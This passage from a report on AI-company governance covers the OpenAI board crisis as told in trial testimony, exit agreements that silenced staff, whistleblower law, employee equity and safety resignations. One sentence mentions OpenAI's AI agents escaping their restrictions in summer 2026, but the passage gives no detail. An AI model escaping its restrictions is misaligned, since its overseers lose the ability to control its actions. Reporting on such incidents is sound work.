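Toner testified that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than for any single reason (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Her best-known example, reported by the Daily Journal, is that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media. Managers may have thought the launch too minor to report, since OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview and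 few people expected its success. But directors can't judge which releases matter if they hear of them when the public does. Another former director who had voted for the dismissal testified to a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it by a form of disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear". In court he said that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). That sounds more thorough than his deposition, in which he said that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came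 from Murati. He had also repeated her second-hand claims that two earlier employers had pushed out Altman and Brockman, and said it "didn't occur" to him to check them with anyone involved.

Murati confirmed much of this in her own testimony. According to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and said he was at times deceptive. But she also called her concerns "completely management related". In a document from September 2022, over a year before the dismissal, she had complained to Altman about constantly changing priorities and asked him to bring his worries to her directly.

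The accusation most relevant to OpenAI's claim to be careful concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which it released in November 2023. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's expert on non-profit practice, asked to assume this was true, said a board could not accept such conduct. However, Murati, testifying about what appears to be the same episode, said that Altman and Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, had given her conflicting accounts and that she made sure the model went through the review. Sutskever, whose memo included the episode, did not know whether the review had taken place. The testimony therefore gives some support to the charge that Altman misled a colleague, but little to the charge that he released the model without a review.

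GPT-4's deployment in India was also in dispute. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists it among the warning signs that led to the dismissal, which seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the cause. Both accounts could be true if the directors worried less about the danger of either model than about whether they were being told the truth about safety reviews. That distinction offers little reassurance to a board responsible for seeing that a company is careful, because the board must rely on what managers tell it about their precautions.

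While cross-examining Altman, Molo named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had sworn that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman disagreed and told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Testimony from four such witnesses is serious for any executive, but they were not four independent sources. Murati supplied most of Sutskever's material, and Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the directors had materially strengthened the board's own concerns. The directors learned about ChatGPT from social media, and because that account did not depend on Murati, it is one of the firmer parts of the case.

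The witnesses had conflicting interests. Sutskever and Murati have both founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever also still owned a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. His evidence against Altman went against his financial interest in OpenAI, so it perhaps deserves more weight, but his criticism of the board served that interest.

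### The dispute over *Decoding Intentions*

In October 2023 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions*, an AI policy paper by Toner and two colleagues. It examines how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say. It defines costly signals as statements or actions on which the sender must follow through or suffer political, reputational or financial harm. Unlike Spence's account, this definition ties the cost to breaking one's word.

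The paper describes four ways to make a signal costly:

- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the outset, for example for testing facilities.
- **Installment costs:** accepting a price in the future, such as continuing verification.
- **Reducible costs:** paying at the start for something that may earn the money back, such as models that are easier to interpret.

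One of the three case studies in "Decoding Intentions" applied the paper's ideas about signaling to companies that release large language models. Toner and her colleagues treated Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude as an installment cost, since Anthropic gave up more the longer it waited. They credited the company with avoiding the hasty corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off elsewhere. They thought OpenAI had sent mixed messages. It had deliberately signaled caution, but attention also went to the way it had launched ChatGPT and to complaints about copyright, data labellers' working conditions, and users getting round its safeguards.

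The comparison enraged Altman, Fortune reported in 2024. Sutskever testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, that he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and that at one point he had supported her removal. He remembered the paper as praising Anthropic but could not recall its criticism of OpenAI.

In an ordinary company, few people would defend a director who publicly rated a competitor's conduct above her own firm's. Toner's defenders can reply that she wrote as a Georgetown researcher, for policymakers, and that her duty as a director was to OpenAI's mission, not its image. Independent directors are of limited use in testing a company's claim to be careful if they may not say that a rival looks more careful. But a published paper was a poor way to hold Altman to account. She could have asked him for an explanation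 at a board meeting, and publishing first made it easier for him to treat the disagreement as a question of her loyalty.

If Altman did lie to other directors about Toner, the paper would not excuse it. A chief executive may argue openly that a director should resign, but the board cannot supervise him if he misleads its members about one another. Had Altman replaced Toner with an ally, he could have counted on three of the six votes, and the other three directors could not have dismissed him. This may help explain why the directors moved so fast.

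### Why the power to dismiss failed

The board could remove Altman, but it had no way to keep OpenAI's staff once he had gone. Most of the staff had a financial reason to want the crisis over. Employees held equity, and the company was arranging for them to sell some of it to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, according to press reports of the time. The sale would fail if the company broke up. Money was not everyone's motive for signing the employees' letter. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his equity, and that he changed sides to save the company.

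Nadella's offer of jobs at Microsoft under Altman made the employees' threat to leave believable. Before the offer, anyone who resigned in protest risked unemployment and the loss of valuable shares. Each new signature also made signing safer, because it made the board more likely to give way, in which case nobody would have to resign. The letter therefore showed that employees wanted Altman back more than they wanted the directors to stay. It was weak evidence about his honesty, since most signatories had never heard what the board held against him.

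If the directors held out, OpenAI's researchers might carry on the same work at Microsoft, where the non-profit would have no say. Even a director who thought Altman untrustworthy could therefore prefer to have him back at OpenAI, under some kind of board. Although Microsoft was an investor without a vote, Nadella was instrumental both in Altman's reinstatement and in choosing the new board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

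The directors also kept their reasons from the people whose support they needed. Murati texted Altman during the crisis that the board had "walked me through all the reasons", but the staff never heard them. Giving examples might have exposed the executives who had complained, and would have given Altman something specific to dispute. Without examples, employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors who seldom came to the office. Sutskever had badly misjudged the staff, whom he had not expected to "feel strongly either way".

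The plan depended most of all on Murati. Toner said that Murati declined to stay as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not tell her team how much her own complaints had contributed to it. Toner called her "remarkably passive" and said that she was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". In her texts, Murati hoped that Nadella could "help undo this". The directors had relied on her as their main source and as Altman's successor, but she had not publicly committed to either role. Shear, whom Murati called "rando twitch guy" in a text to Altman, had no standing with the staff and no time to build it.

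Most of these failures resulted from the board's secrecy. The directors could have sounded out employees, warned Microsoft, or suspended Altman while a law firm investigated. Each step would have given him time to organise against them, as Sutskever feared he would. A board that suspects its chief executive of manipulating people has good reason not to warn him, but a dismissal is more likely to be reversed when the board has prepared less for it.

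Altman later said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure". California Insider reports that when the remark came up at trial, he clarified that the outgoing directors had themselves rehired him and appointed their replacements, which means that nobody legally overruled the board.

### The case against the board

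Many people thought the directors deserved to lose. WilmerHale found they had not given Altman a chance to explain himself, which accountability requires. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo suggested several people the directors might talk to, but he never discussed with the directors whether to follow up, and he did not know whether anyone had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". A court would not convict anyone on evidence gathered this way. Dismissing the head of a company with hundreds of employees is a grave step, even if it requires less proof than a conviction.

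Critics also doubt the directors' judgment about the mission. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, Toner replied, by Sutskever's account, that this would be consistent with the mission. Her reply follows from OpenAI's structure, because a non-profit that exists to make AGI safe might do better to close than to build it badly. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought the answer was "definitely" no at the time. To employees, Toner's reply meant that the board might let their company fail without explaining why.

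Anthropic's part in the weekend added to the suspicion. Sutskever testified that the directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said he was "very unhappy" about it, but remembered the other directors as more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly over practical obstacles. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to Daniela Amodei's husband. None of this shows that the directors dismissed Altman to help Anthropic, and by Sutskever's account the proposal came only after the dismissal. But discussing a takeover with a rival the next day weakened the directors' claim that they were protecting OpenAI's mission.

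These criticisms apply most strongly to how the directors acted, and their decision could still have been right despite the hasty process. Sutskever said that nothing he had learned since had changed his view of the facts about GPT-4 Turbo, though he had changed his mind about how he should have established them. On the testimony so far, the directors had real grounds for distrusting Altman but had not done enough to confirm them before acting. A fuller inquiry might have produced a case that the staff would accept, or it might have shown that a warning or closer supervision was enough. WilmerHale roughly implied the latter when it found that his conduct did not require removal.

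### The board by late 2026

Altman rejoined the new board in March 2024, along with three other executives: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony; and Fidji Simo of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, created a committee on mission and strategy, and set up an anonymous hotline for staff. A hotline lets directors get information without going through the chief executive. With one, the old board might not have had to rely on two unhappy colleagues.

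OpenAI later appointed directors with expertise in finance and safety. In July 2026 David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined the boards of the non-profit and the for-profit company that resulted from OpenAI's October 2025 conversion. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their arrival to a possible stock market debut in 2027. In September Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, joined the non-profit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. While at OpenAI, he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's judgments.

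The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. This power is easier to use than the power to remove the chief executive, which the old board tried to use, because directors who delay a model do not have to find a successor or persuade hundreds of people to accept one, and the staff have less reason to leave. But the committee still has to learn enough from management to know when it should refuse.

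Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He said that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and asked outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had not yet commented publicly on the incidents that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restrictions.

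## Staff who object: exit agreements, resignations and open letters

Outside directors, courts, regulators and reporters depend on employees to tell them what happens inside a company, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. A researcher may know that colleagues rushed a safety test or dropped a promise long before outsiders do. Researchers at the leading AI companies can also find other well-paid work fairly easily, so they risk less by objecting than most workers do. Until May 2024, however, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it.

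### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox made public the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, she wrote that the agreement barred departing staff from criticising the company for life and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

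Many companies use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid a person to criticise the company. They usually offer something extra in return, such as severance pay, so an employee who refuses is no worse off than before. OpenAI instead threatened to take back vested equity, which employees had already worked long enough to own outright, if they turned down its agreement. Business Insider's *documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured departing employees over equity* (2024) explains that technology workers often accept a lower salary in exchange for equity, so OpenAI was threatening to take back pay for work already done.

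Keeping the exit agreements secret did separate harm. Listeners won't read much into a former employee's silence if he can tell them he signed an agreement not to discuss the company. If he can't, they will probably assume he has no complaint. Outsiders trying to judge whether OpenAI was careful would have counted its former staff's silence as evidence that it was.

Sam Altman responded within a day or so. In the statement that *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any document and that he was embarrassed. He also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He added,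 in a message Hasnain quotes from Vox, "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me."

Vox then obtained the documents. A termination letter signed by Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement. Gizmodo reported that some employees had only a week to decide. Altman's signature, dated 10 April 2023, was on the incorporation papers of the company that held the staff's equity. Those papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel the equity or stop former employees from selling it.

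Altman's assurance was less comforting than it sounded because OpenAI could block sales of equity. Its shares did not trade on any exchange, so employees could sell their equity only in sales the company arranged. OpenAI could leave a critic's units untouched and still prevent him from getting any money for them for years. Even if OpenAI never cancelled a unit, the threat could have worked on everyone who received it.

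Altman's signature shows that he had taken legal responsibility for the terms a year before he said he did not know of them. It does not prove that he lied, since chief executives sign many papers prepared by lawyers without reading them. In a declaration to a federal court in April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had by then joined its competitor Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of these practices, according to Fortune (2025). The weaker charge is that nobody in charge bothered to find out what the company was making people sign. That charge requires no inference about Altman's state of mind, and Kwon more or less admitted it.

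OpenAI gave way in under a week. It told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It released them from the ban on criticism, except where the promise was mutual, and removed the clause from its standard exit paperwork. Press coverage based on leaked documents ended the clause after about five years.

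At least one person, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign before any of this was known. He worked on AI governance and left in April 2024, and he said the equity he was risking made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He eventually kept it, but he couldn't have known that when he refused. His refusal, made as an employee rather than an executive, fits Spence's idea of a costly signal better than most acts in the history of these companies.

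Other former staff complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that July. In a letter that the *Washington Post* published, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. Federal rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the Commission. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

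### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had used similar but milder clauses. In July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wrote that he knew of secret non-disparagement agreements at the company. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, confirmed that Anthropic had routinely put such terms into severance agreements. He said the company had never tied them to vested equity and had recently begun removing them because they conflicted with its mission. He also said it would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised a safety concern.

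He also wrote that people who had signed were free to say so, and that "we regret that some previous agreements were unclear on this point". Habryka called this a lie, because the agreements he had seen plainly banned any mention of them. Neel Nanda, a former employee whom Anthropic had by then released from his agreement, said that it had been very explicit and that he did not see how he could have misread it.

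The difference over equity matters, because an employee who gives up severance pay loses an extra but keeps what he has earned. But Anthropic had hidden its clauses as OpenAI had, which made the silence of its former staff just as hard to interpret. It also said nothing publicly about them in the weeks after OpenAI's scandal, when it could have earned credit for disclosing them voluntarily. McCandlish's statement implies that Anthropic began correcting the problem before Habryka wrote, which may well be true, but no outsider could have known. In October 2024 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, and said that any non-disparagement clause would leave them free to disclose that it existed.

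### The law and the reporting channels

Releasing employees from non-disparagement agreements lets them speak after they leave, but does little for those who want to stay. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms on matters of risk, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, support open criticism, and not punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

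California included some of the letter's proposals in SB 53, its law on frontier developers, which took effect in January 2026. The closest federal bill is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It had not become law by late 2026.

| | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn (request to companies) | Current and former employees | Concerns about risk | Board, regulators, an independent body, then the public |
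| SB 53 (in force) | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, colleagues with power to investigate |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, Congress, superiors |

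SB 53 bars developers from making contracts that stop a covered employee from reporting, so a clause like OpenAI's could no longer keep that employee from going to the attorney general. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report monthly, and brief directors and officers quarterly.

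SB 53 protects only some staff and some kinds of disclosure. An engineer who notices something alarming while training models may not have a job that the law covers, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a crime. An employee who thinks the company as a whole is moving too fast has no "specific and substantial danger" to report. SB 53 also doesn't protect staff who talk to the press, although press coverage led OpenAI to change its contracts.

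Reporting channels inside the companies have a similar limit. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since 2024, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 provided for staff to report breaches anonymously and for those reports to go to the board. These channels help directors who want to know about problems. But if only a team of eight knew that a test had been postponed, someone who reports it does not stay anonymous for long, and the company decides how to respond to the report.

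Employees who speak out have reason to fear the consequences. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases that outsiders or staff brought to light, more than the Securities and Exchange Commission or the auditors did. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they were dismissed, left under pressure or had their duties changed for the worse. Employees were much more likely to come forward in health care, where the law gives people who report fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. People who report that a lawful training run is reckless get no such reward.

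### Hiring people who believe

Anthropic relies on a different protection, hiring people who would object. Its co-founders present devotion to the mission as a competitive advantage in recruiting, according to *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a summary of the company's prospectus by the Greek business site newmoney. In the prospectus's risk factors, Anthropic warns investors that competition, the loss of senior people or its own fast growth could pull it away from the mission and damage the culture its success depends on.

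Anthropic tests job candidates for belief in its mission, and Daniela Amodei has said that its culture interviews go back to the beginning. Mint's *Mission vs profit at Anthropic*, relaying a report by Axios, says that some candidates report being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its ambitions for safety's sake and the stock collapsed, though two former employees dispute that the question exists. One anonymous applicant wrote that he had answered honestly that he would not be happy, and that the interviewer did not seem to like it. If the question is asked, it is a poor test, because the desired answer is easy to guess and easy to fake. Applicants now discuss that answer publicly, and some pay coaches thousands of dollars to prepare them.

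Even if the interviews work and everyone who joins believes in the company's mission, that belief could affect employees in different ways. It could make them severe critics, because they have a standard to measure the company by and a reason to care when it falls short. It could equally make them trusting. People who joined because they thought these founders were the right ones to build a dangerous technology will tend to read ambiguous decisions in the founders' favour, much as the public does with a company it admires. They may also conclude that whatever strengthens the company is good for the world. The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press comment, repeats a *Washington Post* report of a former employee who described colleagues as thinking it "responsible" for Anthropic to acquire more power, because they believed they were building AI for everyone's benefit.

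The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of a declining organisation can leave or complain, and that loyalty inclines them to stay and complain. But where leaving is easy, those who care most about quality often go first, and the organisation loses the people whose complaints might have improved it. AI researchers can leave very easily, so each departure over safety makes the remaining staff a little more content on average, even though no one has changed their mind.

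Growth has the same effect. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by the end of September 2026, so more than four in five had joined within 21 months, when the company was already rich and famous. Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of the early employees came from the AI safety community. Three former employees and two other people close to the company told her that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Prominent figures in the safety community have turned against the company. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic cannot select the people who worry most through interviews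 if they no longer apply.

Management research on speaking up gives a rough idea of what to look for. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 people in ordinary white-collar jobs, and 85% recalled at least once feeling unable to raise something important with their bosses. Their main fear was being seen as troublemakers. In *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (2007), Detert and Burris surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers of a restaurant chain. Speaking up was linked more consistently to managers listening and acting on what they heard than to managers inspiring people with a vision, largely because listening made people feel safe.

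The distinction between inspiring staff and listening to them is useful for looking at Anthropic, although making suggestions about running a restaurant is very different from telling a famous founder that he may be endangering the world. Anthropic does plenty to inspire its staff. Dario Amodei holds all-staff sessions known as "Dario Vision Quests", and employees receive bound copies of his 14,000-word essay on the promise of AI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* profile relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026). There is also some sign that he listens, as employees have told outsiders that colleagues put hard questions to him in meetings and on internal message boards, and that he answers them. A record of him changing a decision as a result would be better evidence, but no outsider has one.

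### What the shares do to dissent

At the end of June 2026, options on Anthropic's stock were worth $98.2 billion more than their holders would have to pay to exercise them, according to prospectus figures reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. About $50.1 billion of that had vested. The other $48.1 billion had not, and an employee who resigns normally forfeits unvested options.

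A hypothetical employee holds 100,000 options at the average exercise price of $2.89, half of them vested. At the offering price of $83 a share, they are worth about $8 million before tax. If she resigned, she would lose the unvested half, worth about $4 million. If she stayed and a scandal cut the share price by a tenth, she and every colleague with the same holding would each lose $830,000. OpenAI used its old agreement to threaten people with such losses, but in a listed company, anyone who publishes something damaging imposes them on herself and her friends without any contract.

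The timing of share sales made this worse for a while. Many holders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading, in November 2026, and another 35% only after Anthropic had published its annual results. In the months between, most of an employee's wealth depended on what other people thought of the company.

*Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) offers some evidence that giving employees equity discourages them from speaking out. Companies that misstated their accounts gave ordinary staff more stock options while doing so, and those that gave more were less likely to face a whistleblower. The study can't show that managers granted the options to keep staff quiet, and it concerns fraud, which staff could at least recognise as wrong.

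Money also makes it easier to leave. The woman in the example would leave with about $4 million, enough to live on indefinitely while she criticised her former employer. Someone who had joined a month earlier would have nothing vested and so less freedom, but also less to lose. Wealth therefore probably discourages objections more among people who mean to stay than among those who have already decided to go, and a board needs to hear from the people who stay at least as much.

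Amodei has worried that large financial rewards could make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, which cites Axios via Fortune. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. This reduces their personal gain from a high share price, but donors who want to fund good causes still have a reason to want a high price.

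According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic's prospectus credits the company's culture for "regrettable attrition" of 1% over the twelve months to September. The term means departures that the company would have liked to prevent, so Anthropic decides which ones to count. Even if the figure is taken at face value, people may have stayed because they trust the leaders, because they hope to change things from inside, or because half their options have yet to vest. The value of those options rose so steeply that year that it would have been surprising if many people had left.

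Staff will also have a small formal say. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of stock that carries votes on certain limited matters and no right to profits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. On that reading, staff could refuse to help the founders do so. Whether they would again depends on belief and trust, but here their choice would have legal consequences.

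### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Anthropic exists because its founders resigned from OpenAI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* reports that Dario Amodei later told the *Big Technology Podcast* that anyone who keeps working for leaders whose motives are not sincere is contributing to "something bad". His own employees almost certainly realize that the same reasoning would apply to them if they came to doubt Anthropic's leaders.

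On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that they cared more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety. He added that some people who work on AI think it could threaten human life before the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

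Two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. That is a small number in a company of 5,000, but it is weak evidence of how many agreed privately, because replying meant publicly contradicting their employer shortly before a stock market listing. The replies do show that some staff felt able to do so. Anthropic did not immediately comment on the resignation. It had recently said that it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

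Coxon insisted that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". Sceptics have long suspected that talk of extinction serves to make AI products look powerful, but a resignation is less open to that suspicion than a founder's essay. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. If so, he gave up a great deal of money and gained nothing obvious from the company's success, which supports his sincerity but does not make him right about the danger. Nobody could check his accusation that the companies were generally reckless, whereas Piper's documents showed a particular clause and who had signed it.

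Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, had resigned before him, in February, with a letter that warned "the world is in peril". The State of AI, a newsletter, observed that safety resignations had become a genre with its own conventions: a thread, then a warning, then a shrug from the industry. A reader who has seen four such warnings and no catastrophe may discount the fifth, although repetition ought to make them more credible, because each comes from someone with inside knowledge and something to lose.

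Coxon had an audience, but it was not a forum in Bovens's sense because nobody could compel Anthropic to answer him. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, but this did not make Anthropic explain its decisions. Amodei published the first of his pacing essays four days later, though nothing shows that the resignation prompted it. Nolan reports that on 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters in San Francisco. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

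### Letters that companies sign and letters that they fear

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, had more than 1,100 signatories when it launched, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Two years earlier, nearly half of the thirteen signatories of the Right to Warn letter had stayed anonymous. An employee does not take the same risk by signing a letter that her chief executive supports. The large number of signatories therefore suggests that worry about the pace of AI had become respectable inside the industry, but it does not measure how many people would defy their employers over it.

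A company that endorses the letter gives its staff a text they can hold it to, but commits itself to little as long as it doesn't have to act alone. Anthropic's prospectus commits the company to outside evaluators, but Mowshowitz reads it as treating a slowdown at the frontier as something for the whole industry to do. A company can support the letter without contradicting itself and still carry on at full speed until its competitors agree to stop. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees showed that a letter can achieve much more when its signatories threaten to leave, though they used that power to bring back a chief executive.

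In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract under which Google helped the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and published a set of principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. This was about as clear a victory as staff have won at any large technology company, and it produced a specific written promise that outsiders could check. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge. Its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. No law or contract had obliged Google to keep the promise, and the employees who won it had no vote on whether to withdraw it.

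## OpenAI's change of structure and the Musk trial

Google could drop its pledge because it had no legal duty to keep it. OpenAI's founding promise had more legal force because OpenAI began as a charity, and charities must by law use their assets for their stated purpose. When OpenAI set out to give investors a larger part of the business, two state attorneys general and Elon Musk each tried to enforce that requirement. The attorneys general won conditions through private negotiations, while Musk lost in court because he had sued too late.

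### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

A charity has no owners, and its directors must spend its money on the purpose in its founding documents and may not share out a surplus among themselves. The people a charity exists to help are often too numerous and scattered to sue, so American law leaves enforcement mainly to state attorneys general. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises any charity that does business or holds assets in the state, as the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out.

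Donors have much weaker rights. Someone who makes an outright gift normally gives up any say over it and cannot sue merely because they dislike what the charity later did. A donor who attached terms to the gift has a better chance, because they can argue that the charity held the money in trust for a particular purpose. This rule protects charities from lawsuits by every disappointed donor, but it also means that if the attorney general does nothing, nobody may be able to make the directors explain their decisions.

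A charity may own a business, and it may sell assets if it gets a fair price and spends the proceeds on its purpose. The law therefore never barred OpenAI from making money. But the non-profit existed to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and its control over a company trying to build AGI was arguably its most useful asset. It is hard to say what sum would make up for losing that control.

### From non-profit to public benefit corporation

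When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the caps belonged to the non-profit. Investors also had no vote on the board. The caps supported OpenAI's claim to be more careful than its rivals because they limited how much investors could profit from recklessness.

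In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit would have lost its oversight of the business and become a separate philanthropy, so its directors could not have dismissed the chief executive as they did in 2023. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, pointed out that the philanthropy would have had no explicit connection to AI safety.

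Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024, on the first news of a conversion, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. In California, a group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned the attorney general, Rob Bonta, in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta that month, complained of the petitioners' "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

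OpenAI completed the revised deal on 28 October 2025. CalMatters (2025) reported that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a share worth $130 billion. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI also contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services as part of the deal.

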